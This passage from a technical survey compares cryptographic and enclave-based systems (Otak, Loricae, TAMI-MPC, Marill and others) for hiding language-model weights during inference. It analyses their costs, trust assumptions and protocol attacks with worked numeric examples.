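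Storing keys doesn't reduce the cost of delivering them. Huang and colleagues use a rate of $0.02 per gigabyte, taken from Amazon's prices. At that rate, sending the 65.7 gigabytes of keys for a single GPT-Neo pass costs about $1.30.

Requests in a batch share the same communication rounds. On the fastest wide-area network, batching 128 requests raised BERT-base's online throughput 25-fold. With preparation included, the gain was only 6.4-fold, because every request still needs its own keys. Users also have to wait for the whole batch.

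Huang and colleagues consider the wide-area results more realistic, because servers in one building under one operator are unlikely to be independent. If the servers are instead kept independent by running them in different vendors' enclaves, as they could be for PUMA, the local-network results are a reasonable guide to speed.

### Protection against malicious servers

Sigma and FuseFSS assume semi-honest servers. An attacker who can change the program in one enclave could, for example, add 1 to a masked value midway through the model. The other server would continue with the wrong value, and the final answer would shift by an amount that depends on the weights. If the attacker also submits the prompts and reads the answers, they can test one layer at a time, which an ordinary user cannot do.

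Protocols for malicious parties detect such changes, but the checks have made them slow on language models. In earlier frameworks, the traffic for non-linear functions grew with the square of the number of parties. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to linear growth. It also keeps the number of online rounds constant, which makes it less sensitive to the distance between parties. SMASH ran up to 18.9 times as fast as earlier frameworks and sent up to 103 times less data. Those frameworks also protect against malicious parties, so these ratios don't measure its overhead relative to Sigma.

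*Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring that overhead. Its three-party system uses function secret sharing with keys that the parties can verify. On BERT and GPT-2, its online speed matched or exceeded that of several semi-honest systems, including BOLT and BumbleBee, but those two are much slower than Sigma. In *FuseFSS*'s CPU tests, each took about five minutes to run a BERT model on 128 tokens, although the paper cautions that the hardware and protocols differ too much for a direct comparison.

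## Otak: joint computation between enclaves of different vendors

Sigma and FuseFSS both need a dealer, a machine that knows every mask. Otak, a 2020 system by Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues, divides the dealer's work among several machines, including enclaves from three vendors, so that none of them knows all the masks. They designed it for an owner who wants two cloud providers to run a model without either seeing the weights (*Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*). It is a direct precedent for joint computation between different vendors' enclaves, although the enclaves do only a small part of the work.

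### Where the weights are

Otak runs on two clouds, such as Microsoft Azure and Amazon's AWS. Each cloud has some ordinary machines and three enclaves, each from a different vendor. The table shows what they do in each phase.

| Phase | How often | Ordinary machines | Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Once | Create an encryption key that is split between the clouds | Agree on a common random seed |
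| Model loading | Once per model | Receive shares of the weights and mask them | Nothing |
| Preprocessing | Once per request | Create Beaver triples | Create keys for non-linear functions |
| Online | Once per request | Compute the answer | Nothing |

The common seed lets the enclaves at both clouds produce the same keys independently. The enclaves at each cloud pass one half of every key pair to the ordinary machines beside them, so no keys have to cross the slow and expensive connection between the clouds.

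To load a model, the owner splits the weights W into two additive shares and sends one to each cloud. The ordinary machines at each cloud generate a random share of a mask B and subtract it from their share of W. The clouds then exchange the results and add them, so both hold the masked weights W − B, but each has only its own share of B.

Preprocessing creates a triple for every matrix product and function-secret-sharing keys for every non-linear function. As in Sigma, these can be ready before a request arrives.

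In the online phase, the user splits the input into two shares and sends one to each cloud. The ordinary machines compute the layers using the triples and keys, and each cloud returns its share of the answer. The enclaves never receive the weights, even as shares.

### Triples without a dealer

In an earlier version, the enclaves also created the triples. They had to multiply matrices and keep track of B between requests, which required a lot of code. Having access to B also made them as risky as Sigma's dealer.

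In the final design, the ordinary machines create the triples themselves using homomorphic secret sharing, which lets two parties compute shares of a product from encrypted inputs. This method uses the encryption key s from the setup phase, and each cloud has only a share of s.

1. While loading the model, the clouds convert their shares of B into shares of B × s. They do this with garbled circuits, a general two-party method in which one party sends the other an encrypted version of the whole computation. The method is expensive, but this step happens only once per model.
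2. For each new triple, each cloud draws its share of a random vector a, encrypts it and sends it to the other cloud.
3. Each cloud adds the two ciphertexts to get an encryption of a. Neither can decrypt it without the other's share of s.
4. Decrypting a ciphertext consists mainly of multiplying it by s. Each cloud multiplies it by its share of B × s instead, which gives it a share of aB.

This completes the triple, and no machine has had access to a or B. For a vector of 128 numbers and a 128 × 128 matrix, the clouds exchange data averaging 16 times the size of the vector, compared with more than 1,000 times for earlier methods based on homomorphic encryption.

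Otak sends less data than DELPHI, an earlier two-party system, because it packs several vectors into one ciphertext, which has room for 8,192 numbers. The saving shrinks as the vectors get longer and disappears when they reach 8,192 numbers. Vectors in LLaMA-7B typically have 4,096 numbers, so a language model would benefit much less than the small networks that Nawaz and colleagues tested.

### Why the enclaves still matter

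An enclave that does not hold the weights could still help an attacker find them. Before each non-linear function, the clouds reveal the result z of a matrix product under a random mask r. If a single enclave created the key for that function, it would hold r. An attacker who could read both this enclave and the ordinary machines beside it could then remove the mask and see z.

Applying the function to z gives the input of the next layer. The attacker would therefore learn the input and output of every matrix product after the first. For a matrix with 1,024 rows, about 1,024 independent inputs would be enough to solve for the weights.

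Otak prevents this by having three enclaves create each key jointly, so that a flaw in one vendor's hardware does not reveal r.

### Three enclaves, one key

Otak's enclaves create keys for only two kinds of function. A point function returns a chosen value at one input and zero everywhere else, and an interval function returns a chosen value between two bounds and zero outside them. The clouds build all the other functions from these. For example, they build ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, from six interval functions.

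Finding the larger of two numbers is harder because arithmetic wraps around. Modulo 7, suppose 4, 5 and 6 stand for −3, −2 and −1. To compare 5 with 3, one might check whether 5 − 3 = 2 is positive. It is, but 5 stands for −2 and is the smaller number. Otak therefore uses two formulas:

- If x and y have the same sign, the larger is ReLU(x − y) + y.
- If they have different signs, the larger is ReLU(x) + ReLU(y).

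The clouds compute both and use a shared secret bit to select the right one, so neither learns the signs. This takes two rounds.

Each key comes from a tree of random seeds, with one level for each bit of the input (52 in Otak). At each level, a pseudorandom generator expands a short seed into a longer string of random-looking bits, which contains the seeds for the next level. If the three enclaves built this tree with a general three-party protocol such as ABY3, which shares numbers in the same way as PUMA, most of the work would be running the generator on shares.

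Nawaz and colleagues replaced it with a generator that the enclaves can run separately. It cuts the seed x into three blocks, expands each with an ordinary generator g, and combines the results with XOR, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ:

G(x) = g(x[0]) ⊕ g(x[1]) ⊕ g(x[2])

As a small example, suppose the seed is 10 01 11, with two bits in each block, and g expands 10 to 0011, 01 to 1100 and 11 to 1001. Each enclave starts with a share of the seed, and the XOR of the three shares is the seed.

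| | Enclave 0 | Enclave 1 | Enclave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the seed | 01 11 00 | 11 00 10 | 00 10 01 |
| Blocks it collects | 01, 11, 00 | 11, 00, 10 | 00, 10, 01 |
| XOR of these blocks | 10 | 01 | 11 |
| Result after expansion | 0011 | 1100 | 1001 |

Enclave 0 collects the first block of every share, enclave 1 the second, and enclave 2 the third. Each reconstructs its block of the seed and expands it without further messages. The XOR of the three results is 0110, which is G(x), so each enclave already has a share of the expanded seed for the next step.

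An attacker who can read one enclave learns that enclave's block but cannot compute G(x). Nawaz and colleagues prove that the remaining share looks random even to someone who knows two of the three blocks.

The enclaves need to exchange only the short blocks, so creating a key takes about 60 kilobytes of traffic, compared with 1.6 megabytes with ABY3.

However, the new generator makes the keys slower to use. The clouds must run the same generator when they evaluate a key, and it takes three expansions instead of one. Evaluating an interval function took 169 microseconds, compared with 29 for keys from a single enclave, and creating the key took 440 microseconds instead of 64.

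### What Otak tolerates

Nawaz and colleagues prove that Otak stays secure even if an attacker can read all the ordinary machines at one cloud and one vendor's enclaves at both clouds. The proof assumes that the attacker is semi-honest. It treats a vendor's enclaves at both clouds as compromised together, because a flaw in one would probably affect the other.

In its original form, Otak does not protect the weights from an attacker who controls the ordinary machines at both clouds. These machines hold the shares of the weights in readable memory, so colluding administrators at the two providers could add their shares and obtain the model without breaking any enclave.

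An owner could reduce this risk by also running the ordinary machines' work in enclaves, for example Intel's at the first cloud and AMD's at the second. The enclaves that create the keys could come from Intel, AMD and a third vendor. Breaking Intel's enclaves would then expose the first cloud's shares of the weights and the Intel part of the key generation at both clouds. The proof allows this combination, and the same is true for breaking AMD's enclaves. Breaking the third vendor's enclaves would expose less. As with PUMA in enclaves, colluding providers that follow the protocol would have to break two vendors' hardware to get the weights.

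This arrangement would put much more code inside enclaves. Otak's own enclaves run 1,300 lines, whereas two earlier systems that run the whole model in an enclave have 19,000 and 38,000. The full Otak prototype adds 17,000 lines to existing libraries. Both clouds would also run the same program, so a single software bug could expose both shares of the weights, even if the clouds used hardware from different vendors.

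Using enclaves for everything would not stop a malicious host either, because the host can still feed an enclave false inputs, such as altered correlated randomness (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Loricae*).

### The price of three vendors

ReLU shows most directly what the extra vendors add. The table includes both preprocessing and online work.

| Method | Processor time | Traffic inside the clouds | Traffic between the clouds |
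|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled circuits | 0.45 ms | None | 8.3 KB |
| Otak, one enclave per cloud | 1.3 ms | 13.9 KB | 18 bytes |
| Otak, three enclaves per cloud | 5.8 ms | 336.8 KB | 18 bytes |

Moving from one enclave to three increased processor time 4.5- to 7-fold and local traffic 24- to 52-fold across the five non-linear functions that Nawaz and colleagues tested. Traffic between the clouds did not change, because the three enclaves at each cloud exchange messages only with each other.

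The largest model in the tests was ResNet-32, an image-recognition network with 32 layers. The table compares Otak with DELPHI and with the more efficient of two versions of SPDZ, a general system for joint computation. DELPHI solves an easier problem, because one of its two servers holds the weights in plaintext.

| System | Hides the weights from both clouds | Traffic between the clouds, per image | Cost of 1,000 images |
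|---|---|---|---|
| SPDZ | Yes | 53.3 GB | $4,919 |
| DELPHI | No | 6 GB | $302 |
| Otak, one enclave per cloud | Yes | 60 MB | $11 |
| Otak, three enclaves per cloud | Yes | 60 MB | $56 |

Three vendors therefore cost about five times as much as one, although Otak remains far cheaper than SPDZ. About $3 of the $56 pays for traffic, and the rest pays for processor time. At 1.5 to 7.9 cents per hour, that is between 40 minutes and three and a half hours of processor time per image, which can be split across many cores.

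DELPHI's cost is almost entirely bandwidth, which Nawaz and colleagues priced at $0.05 per gigabyte. At the $0.02 per gigabyte that Huang and colleagues used for Sigma, DELPHI would cost about $122 and Otak $54, so Otak's cost advantage would fall from more than fivefold to just over twofold.

The low cost also depends on free traffic inside each cloud. ResNet-32 applies ReLU about 300,000 times per image, and each application requires 337 kilobytes of traffic, so the enclaves would exchange roughly 100 gigabytes per image. Cloud providers usually don't charge for traffic within a single data-centre zone, and Nawaz and colleagues counted it as free. At their price for traffic between clouds, this exchange would add about $5,000 per 1,000 images and make Otak as expensive as SPDZ. So an owner would need a cloud that offers all three vendors' enclaves in the same zone.

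Otak took up to 10.2 times as long as DELPHI to answer, partly because Otak also hides the weights. It was between 2.6 and 262 times as fast as SPDZ, depending on the model. On a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, Otak was 2.45 times as fast as SecureML, which also hides the weights from both servers (about 61 milliseconds compared with 150).

ResNet-32 classified 68.3% of images correctly under Otak and 69.8% in ordinary software. The other four models lost between 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. Nawaz and colleagues attribute the losses to fixed-point numbers.

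### What the prototype did not test

Nawaz and colleagues ran the prototype on two Intel SGX machines and an ordinary AMD machine, which stood in for the third enclave, because the clouds offered only SGX enclaves at the time. The experiment shows how much work the three-party protocol requires, but it doesn't test whether three vendors' enclaves can attest to each other or how fast they would run together. The AMD machine was in Washington State and the SGX machines were in Virginia, so the measured delays may be longer than they would be within one data centre.

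All the models were small image and speech networks without attention layers. Otak has no method for softmax as a whole or for the normalization in transformers. Sigma and FuseFSS show that function secret sharing can handle these steps, so three enclaves could in principle create the extra keys they need too.

However, the traffic would be a serious obstacle. LLaMA-7B applies SiLU about 352,000 times per token. If each use required as much work as one ReLU in Otak, SiLU alone would take about 34 minutes of processor time and 119 gigabytes of local traffic per token. With a single enclave per cloud, the traffic would be about 5 gigabytes. FuseFSS, which trusts its dealer completely, needs only about 1.3 gigabytes of keys per token for all the functions in the model. A newer way of creating keys jointly might reduce the gap, but Otak's measurements suggest that dividing the dealer among vendors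 could require more computation and traffic than any other part of the system.

### Later systems

A search for later work found no system that runs a whole language model as a joint computation between different vendors' enclaves. The closest is TeeDAO, which Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) built for key-value stores, cryptocurrency wallets and joint data analysis. It stores secrets as shares in a group of enclaves and can compute on them. Unlike Otak's prototype, it ran on several kinds of real enclave: Intel's SGX and TDX, and CSV from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon.

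TeeDAO mainly addresses what happens after one vendor's enclaves are broken. The enclaves vote on which enclaves belong to the group, using attestation reports and the vendors' lists of revoked hardware, so no single administrator can change the membership. When they expel a broken enclave, they also replace the shares of every secret, as Shamir proposed for keys.

Xu and colleagues report that TeeDAO added less than 10% to the running time of most joint computations, and up to 18% for more complex ones such as machine learning. Their baseline was an ordinary joint computation that also withstands malicious parties, so the percentages measure the overhead of the TeeDAO framework and exclude the much larger overhead of computing on shares.

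A group of 3t + 1 enclaves tolerates t corrupt members, so four enclaves tolerate one. With only three kinds of enclave, at least one kind must account for at least t + 1 members, and an attacker who broke that kind could restore the secrets from the stolen shares. Xu and colleagues treat each version of a vendor's hardware as a separate implementation and assume that each requires a different exploit. This makes it easier to keep the number of corrupt members within t, but it provides weaker diversity than using different vendors. Two of the three platforms in their prototype come from Intel, and a flaw that both share could expose more than t members at once.

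Splitting small secrets across enclaves from several vendors is already practical. Xu and colleagues cite SVR3, which the messaging service Signal uses to help people recover their keys. It spreads shares of each user's secret over Intel SGX, AMD SEV and Amazon's Nitro enclaves at different cloud providers. Like threshold key release, SVR3 does not have to run a model on the shares.

Overhead is a likely reason nobody has extended this to language models. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that large overheads have restricted joint computation to a narrow set of deployments. Serving enclaves have so much less overhead that an owner has little incentive to use shares unless they seriously worry that a vendor's enclave will be broken.

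Some systems divide a model among different enclaves without secret sharing. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) describes a network that assigns parts of a model to CPU and GPU enclaves according to their computing power and encrypts the traffic between them. This avoids the overhead of computing on shares, but an attacker who breaks one kind of enclave gets every part of the model that runs on it.

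## Loricae: what enclaves add to a joint computation

Otak's enclaves only prepare keys, but an owner could also run every computing party inside an enclave, as suggested above for PUMA. Li and colleagues, who built Loricae, ask what this adds. Trustworthy enclaves can run the model on plaintext weights, so computing on shares only slows them down, and it is unclear what enclaves contribute if they aren't trustworthy.

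Loricae argues that an enclave can remain useful after a side-channel attack, because the attacker can usually read data but not change the program. Secret sharing makes up for the lost secrecy, while the enclave still ensures that each party runs the right program.

### Three models of an enclave

Li and colleagues call their version a filmy enclave. It lies between two older models.

| Model | Ordinary data | Cryptographic keys | Program integrity |
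|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trusted | Secret | Secret | Holds |
| Filmy | May leak | Secret | Holds |
| Transparent | May leak | May leak, except the attestation signing key | Holds |

With fully trusted enclaves, shares are unnecessary. In the standard version of this trust model, every party to a joint computation needs its own enclave unless the parties have some other trusted set-up. *More from Less* (Bayreuther, Berger and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by using attestations that are valid for only one recipient in one run, so a single enclave is enough. But a model owner who relies on a single enclave again depends on one vendor.

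A transparent enclave can still prove which program it ran, because its attestation key is safe. But the keys that protect its messages may leak, so an operator could alter what the enclaves send each other. Li and colleagues conclude that such enclaves can hardly strengthen a joint computation.

The filmy model assumes that keys are easier to protect than other data. Experts write and audit cryptographic libraries so that their running time and memory accesses don't depend on the keys. Doing this for every program that might run in an enclave is much harder. Li and colleagues also point out that attestation relies partly on software, so anyone who trusts its signing key has little reason to distrust other keys that get the same care. They acknowledge that current enclaves only approximate this model, and recommend extra hardware protection for cryptographic operations.

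### From semi-honest to malicious

Attestation lets the parties in a semi-honest protocol check that they all run the approved program, and the enclaves prevent the operators from changing it afterwards. The enclaves also encrypt and tag their messages. In the earlier addition of 77 and 50, a malicious second party could report 94 instead of 93. If that party runs in an enclave, its operator cannot do this, because the enclave computes and tags 93, and the other party rejects any altered message.

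The operator may still be able to read everything the enclave computes, including its shares. A semi-honest party would see the same data, and the protocol already keeps the weights secret from such a party.

Li and colleagues cite a cryptographic protocol whose version for malicious parties has 16 times the overhead of its semi-honest one. In Loricae, the enclaves attest to each other at the start and don't have to prove each later step. With additive shares, Loricae tolerates malicious operators at all but one of the parties. Any operator can still stop the computation by switching off a machine.

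### Old data from outside the enclave

However, running a semi-honest protocol in enclaves is not enough. An enclave has limited memory and loses its contents when it stops, so it must store some data on the operator's disk, including correlated randomness prepared in advance and intermediate results (checkpoints) that let a computation continue after a crash.

Enclaves can seal such data by encrypting and tagging it with a key that only the same program on the same processor can derive again. The operator cannot read or alter sealed data but can replace it with data the enclave sealed earlier.

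Suppose two servers multiply 77 by 50 modulo 256 with the Beaver triple from the Sigma example, where a = 30, b = 12 and c = 104. They also have a triple for a later multiplication, where a = 9, b = 20 and c = 180. Server 1's operator gives its enclave the share of the later triple too early.

| | Server 0, first triple | Server 1, later triple | Sum modulo 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a | 100 | 215 | 59 |
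| Share of b | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Share of c | 60 | 80 | 140 |

Both shares are genuine, but they don't belong together. The product 59 × 22 is 18 modulo 256, not 140, so the result of the multiplication is too large by 122, and the servers get 132 instead of 10. In a language model, an attacker could exploit this error the same way as an altered value in Sigma.

Checkpoints are harder to protect because the parties sometimes have a good reason to repeat a step. Suppose three parties hold Shamir shares of the result 11, modulo 17. P₁ and P₂ save their shares, but P₃ crashes before saving. The parties repeat the step with fresh random numbers and get new shares of the same result. P₂'s operator now has two valid checkpoints, so it crashes its enclave and restarts it from the older one.

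| | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 16 | 4 | 9 |
| Second run | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| After P₂ restarts | 13 | 4 | 0 |

Combining the shares of P₁ and P₂ now gives 5 instead of 11. In Li and colleagues' five-party version of this attack, a second corrupt operator causes the first crash on purpose.

Loricae prevents both attacks by sealing each stored item together with a label that identifies the session, the participating enclaves, and the item's triple or step. The enclaves agree at the start on the session and the first unused triple, so each can then compute the next label to expect without communicating with the others.

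After a crash, the enclaves start a new session and agree on which session the last checkpoints came from. In the example, P₂'s share of 4 dates from before P₃'s crash, and its share of 15 dates from the session after it. When P₂ restarts, its enclave rejects the 4 because it does not come from the later session.

With a language model, other data such as Sigma's keys and PUMA's weight shares would also need these labels. Otherwise, an operator could load shares from an earlier version of the model. A replacement machine cannot open data sealed on the old one, so a party whose machine fails permanently needs a new copy of its weight shares.

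### How fast Loricae is

Li and colleagues added their protections to seven semi-honest protocols in MP-SPDZ, an open-source library for joint computation. They compared each protected version with its semi-honest original and with an existing version that resists malicious parties. All the main tests ran in Intel SGX enclaves, so they don't cover a mix of vendors.

Of the four workloads, the two small ones were comparing two lists of ten integers and computing a sigmoid, a simple non-linear function. The two larger ones were looking up a secret position in a list of 10,000 entries and running a neural network on a million input samples. None of the four was a language model. Most tests used two or three parties, depending on the protocol, and one series used up to nine.

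According to the paper's introduction, Loricae was 1.2 to 71.4 times as fast as earlier malicious-security protocols on a local network, and 1.2 to 32 times as fast on a wide-area network. The figures in the detailed results are different.

| Network | Workload and protocols | Speed relative to earlier malicious-security protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Small tasks, honest majority | 1.2 times on average |
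| Local | Small tasks, no honest majority | 71.4 times on average |
| Local | Larger tasks | 1.2 to 32 times |
| Wide-area | All tasks | 1.1 to 2,619.9 times, 10.8 on average |

The figure of 71.4 is therefore an average for small tasks, and the range up to 32 is for larger tasks on the local network. The wide-area network was simulated, with a round trip of 40 milliseconds and a bandwidth of only 40 megabits per second. Such a connection particularly disadvantages protocols in which the parties send a lot of data to check each other's work.

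The gain also depends on how many parties may be corrupt. Without an honest majority, the cryptographic checks add a lot of overhead, most of which enclaves avoid. PUMA assumes that two of its three parties are honest, which greatly reduces the overhead of the checks. In the small local tests, Loricae was slightly slower than the cryptographic version for replicated sharing, which PUMA uses, because of the software that runs programs inside SGX.

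Loricae took on average 2.2 times as long as the semi-honest originals on the small local tasks and 1.7 times as long on the larger ones. On the wide-area network, the difference was negligible because the parties spent most of their time communicating. Li and colleagues also ran the neural network in an AMD confidential virtual machine. It took 1.3 times as long as the semi-honest version with one form of replicated sharing and 1.7 times as long with another.

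Enclaves become more useful as the number of parties grows. In one example, cryptographic checks slowed the computation 18-fold with three parties and 55-fold with nine, while Loricae's slowdown stayed roughly stable.

### When one vendor's protection fails completely

Li and colleagues prove Loricae secure on the assumption that attackers cannot change the program inside an enclave or steal its keys. Recent attacks cast doubt on both parts of this assumption.

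In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that attestation reported as fully up to date. They needed physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they also extracted signing keys from a cryptographic library whose running time doesn't depend on the key. The filmy model relies on this kind of library to keep keys secret. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their protection.

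The same approach worked against both vendors, so an operator who hosts an Intel party and an AMD party might be able to break both. Chuang and colleagues describe two defences that some enclave networks are adopting: checking that the hardware is in a secure location, and giving secrets only to specific, approved processors.

An attacker can break program integrity without physical access. *StackWarp* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that breaks the integrity of confidential virtual machines. According to a press release by Theobald (2026), also titled *StackWarp*, the flaw affects processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. SecurityWeek considers real-world attacks unlikely and reports that AMD has published an advisory.

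The table compares how such failures affect a semi-honest protocol in enclaves, as in Loricae, and a protocol with its own cryptographic checks. It assumes that each party uses a different vendor's hardware and that the protocol tolerates one corrupt party.

| What fails at one vendor | Semi-honest protocol in enclaves | Malicious-security protocol in enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of ordinary data | The weights stay secret | The weights stay secret |
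| Program integrity | Secrecy and correct answers are no longer guaranteed | The weights stay secret, and honest parties can detect cheating |
| Attestation keys | An impostor can join as that vendor's party and cheat | An impostor can join, but the cryptographic checks still apply |

Even in Loricae, a complete break at one vendor doesn't directly reveal the weights. The attacker gets only one party's shares and can learn more only by sending false messages and observing the results. How much this would reveal depends on the protocol, but the security proof no longer limits it.

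Li and colleagues' formal model has a single manufacturer whose key signs every attestation. An owner who uses several vendors should specify which vendor's enclave each party must use. Otherwise, an attacker with one vendor's attestation keys could pose as all the parties and receive every share of the weights.

De Viti, Sheff and colleagues (2025) designed *CoVault* for the case in which one vendor's enclave becomes malicious. It analyses personal data, for example to track epidemics, and places each party in a different vendor's enclave. They warn that with a semi-honest protocol, an active attack on one enclave would destroy all security, so CoVault, like SMASH, relies on cryptography to resist malicious parties.

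CoVault's prototype uses a two-party protocol called DualEx, which runs a semi-honest computation twice, reversing the parties' roles for the second run, and compares the results. This takes slightly more than twice the computing resources of a single run but about the same time. In the worst case, an attacker can learn one bit of information, which would matter little for a model with billions of weights. But DualEx uses garbled circuits, which suit comparisons and database queries better than the large matrix products in a language model.

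An owner who mainly fears dishonest operators and side channels can reasonably use Loricae's method. But if the owner splits the weights because one vendor's enclaves might fail completely, they need a protocol that resists malicious parties without relying on enclaves. With three parties and an honest majority, such a protocol may add little to the running time on a fast network.

### TAMI-MPC: fewer rounds, more trust

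Enclaves can also reduce communication. Two parties without a dealer often create Beaver triples using oblivious transfer, in which one party receives one of two numbers without revealing which. In Loricae, the parties' enclaves can derive these numbers from a common random seed instead of sending them. This and a related optimization made the preparation phase 1.1 to 2.3 times as fast.

*TAMI-MPC* (Li, Totonchi Asl and colleagues, 2026), a separate project, uses common seeds to speed up the comparisons in non-linear functions. The usual method splits a 32-bit number into eight blocks of four bits, compares each block, and merges the eight results in pairs. Merging takes three rounds, because eight results become four, then two, then one. TAMI-MPC compares the blocks in one round instead of two, and merges all eight results in one round.

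The merging step multiplies bits. To multiply three secret bits u, v and w in one round, the parties hide them with random bits r, s and t and reveal u′ = u ⊕ r, v′ = v ⊕ s and w′ = w ⊕ t. The product is then

uvw = u′v′w′ ⊕ r·v′w′ ⊕ s·u′w′ ⊕ t·u′v′ ⊕ rs·w′ ⊕ rt·v′ ⊕ st·u′ ⊕ rst

For example, if all three secret bits are 1 and the masks r, s and t are 1, 0 and 1, the parties reveal 0, 1 and 0. Only the term rt·v′ equals 1, so the sum of the terms is 1, which is the correct product. If the parties already have shares of r, s, t and all their products, they can compute their shares of the result locally.

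Three bits require seven such values and eight bits require 255, so the preparation grows quickly with the number of bits. TAMI-MPC reuses values that appear in several products, and the enclaves generate all the values from the common seed without exchanging messages.

The table compares TAMI-MPC with BumbleBee, an earlier two-party system, on BERT-base.

| Network | Bandwidth | Delay | BumbleBee | TAMI-MPC |
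|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 3 Gbit/s | 0.3 ms | 701 s | 272 s |
| Wide-area | 200 Mbit/s | 50 ms | 1,761 s | 309 s |
| Mobile | 100 Mbit/s | 80 ms | 2,828 s | 380 s |

BumbleBee took four times as long on the mobile network as on the local one, but TAMI-MPC took only 40% longer. TAMI-MPC also introduces a hardware accelerator, and these totals don't show how much each improvement contributed. Even the shortest time is far longer than FuseFSS's online time, although FuseFSS uses GPUs and a dealer.

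TAMI-MPC requires more trust in the enclaves, because each one can derive masks that the other party must not know. Li, Totonchi Asl and colleagues acknowledge that leaked masks could reveal the weights. The server has the weights in plaintext, and the masks hide the results of its matrix products from the user. A user who broke their own enclave during preparation could remove the masks and eventually solve for the weights. The enclaves discard the masks before the online phase, so a break that begins later should not expose them.

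*TEE-Assisted Authenticated MPC for Resource Constrained Edge_Intelligence* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) also uses the enclave only in the preparation phase, but combines it with an authenticated protocol for networks of small devices.

An owner could adapt TAMI-MPC's method for two servers that hold only shares of the weights. But if the servers used different vendors' enclaves, breaking either vendor's enclave during preparation could expose the masks. To prevent this, Otak splits the same kind of secret among three vendors.

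## Marill and other designs that hide only part of the weights

A serving enclave is fast but holds the whole model in plaintext, while PUMA hides every weight but takes minutes per token. Some designs try to combine speed with secrecy by computing on shares only where the weights are secret, by dividing the layers among several enclaves, or by letting an ordinary GPU work on disguised weights.

### Sharing only the fine-tuned layers

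Many companies start with a language model whose weights are public and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Rathee, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* that only the weights changed by fine-tuning need protection. Their framework, Marill, fine-tunes a model in a way that reduces the joint computation.

Marill is designed for a provider who wants to hide the weights from the user and a user who wants to hide the prompt from the provider. An owner who splits the weights among several enclaves could use the same techniques, because they reduce the number of operations on shares no matter who holds the shares.

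The simplest technique is layer freezing, in which fine-tuning changes only the last layers of the model. The user's device runs the earlier layers in plaintext, since anyone can download them, and splits the result into shares. The parties then jointly run only the last layers. The user receives the new token, and the device repeats the process by running that token through the public layers.

The private layers have to come last. The parties must not reveal any intermediate value that depends on a secret weight, so after the first private layer they have to compute every non-linear function on shares, even in layers whose weights are public. The user sees the input to the first private layer, but this reveals nothing about the secret weights because it depends only on the prompt and the public weights.

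Rathee and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA-3B, a public model with 3 billion parameters and 26 layers. Freezing half the layers roughly halved time and traffic. When fine-tuning changed only the last four layers, prefill was more than six times as fast. Freezing also removes the secret vocabulary lookup that slowed PUMA.

### Low-rank adaptation and merged heads

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a public weight matrix W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it. For an input X, the layer computes

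X(W + AB) = XW + (XA)B

Software normally adds AB to W after training, which makes every weight in the matrix private. Marill keeps AB separate so that W can stay public. As in FuseFSS, multiplying shares by public weights requires no messages, so only A and B require multiplications between secret numbers.

If W is 3,200 by 3,200, it contains 10.24 million weights. If A is 3,200 by 64 and B is 64 by 3,200, together they contain 409,600 weights. The parties therefore need 25 times fewer secret multiplications per token, provided they multiply X by A first and then multiply the result by B. Computing AB first would produce a full-sized secret matrix again.

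LoRA doesn't reduce the number of non-linear functions. In three-party systems and two-party systems with a dealer, these functions and truncation took more than 88% of the time for a text of 2,048 tokens. Much of that work comes from attention, where each head scores every token against the others and applies its own softmax. With 2,048 tokens and 32 heads, an attention layer produces about 134 million scores.

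Head merging combines groups of heads, for example four into one, which reduces the number of attention scores to about 34 million. The merged head is four times as wide, so the layer keeps all its weights. Merging helps a joint computation because the work of softmax and truncation in attention depends on the number of scores, not on the width of the heads. It would barely help an ordinary server, because the matrix products involve as much arithmetic as before.

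### What Marill saves

Rathee and colleagues ran the joint computations on machines connected by a 16-gigabit network with a delay of 0.1 milliseconds. The table compares each technique with full fine-tuning, which makes all the weights private.

| Parties | Phase | Technique | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Prefill | LoRA | 4.9 times |
| Two | Decode | LoRA | 2.2 times |
| Three, or two with a dealer | Prefill | Head merging | 2.1 to 2.4 times |
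| Three, or two with a dealer | Decode | LoRA | 1.8 to 1.9 times |
| All arrangements | Both | Freezing half the layers | About 2 times |

Combining freezing with the better of the other two techniques made inference 3.6 to 11.3 times as fast and reduced traffic by a factor of 2.4 to 6.9. The two-party tests used texts of only 64 tokens because longer ones needed too much memory, while the other tests used 2,048. Even the largest speedup would only reduce PUMA's 164 seconds per token to about 15.

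The changes can also make the answers worse. To limit this, Rathee and colleagues trained the modified models to imitate a fully fine-tuned one. The next table shows the share of programming problems that a different model, with 1.3 billion parameters, solved on its first attempt.

| Version of the model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 61% |
| Half the layers frozen | 56.7% |
| Half the layers removed | 49.4% |
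| Similar heads merged in groups of four | 57.9% |
| Neighbouring heads merged in groups of four | 50.0% |
| Three quarters of the heads removed | 49.4% |
| Half the layers frozen and similar heads merged | 55.5% |

Merging works well only if the heads in a group behave similarly. On a chatbot test, head merging preserved 87% of the fully fine-tuned model's performance. LoRA alone preserved more than 95% on all three tasks, but combining it with freezing sometimes caused a large drop in performance. An owner may therefore have to give up some of the speedup to keep the quality.

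Marill assumes semi-honest parties. A malicious user could send the first private layer values that no real prompt would produce and try to learn the weights from the answers. Rathee and colleagues suggest requiring a zero-knowledge proof that the values came from a real prompt, but this would add computation for every token.

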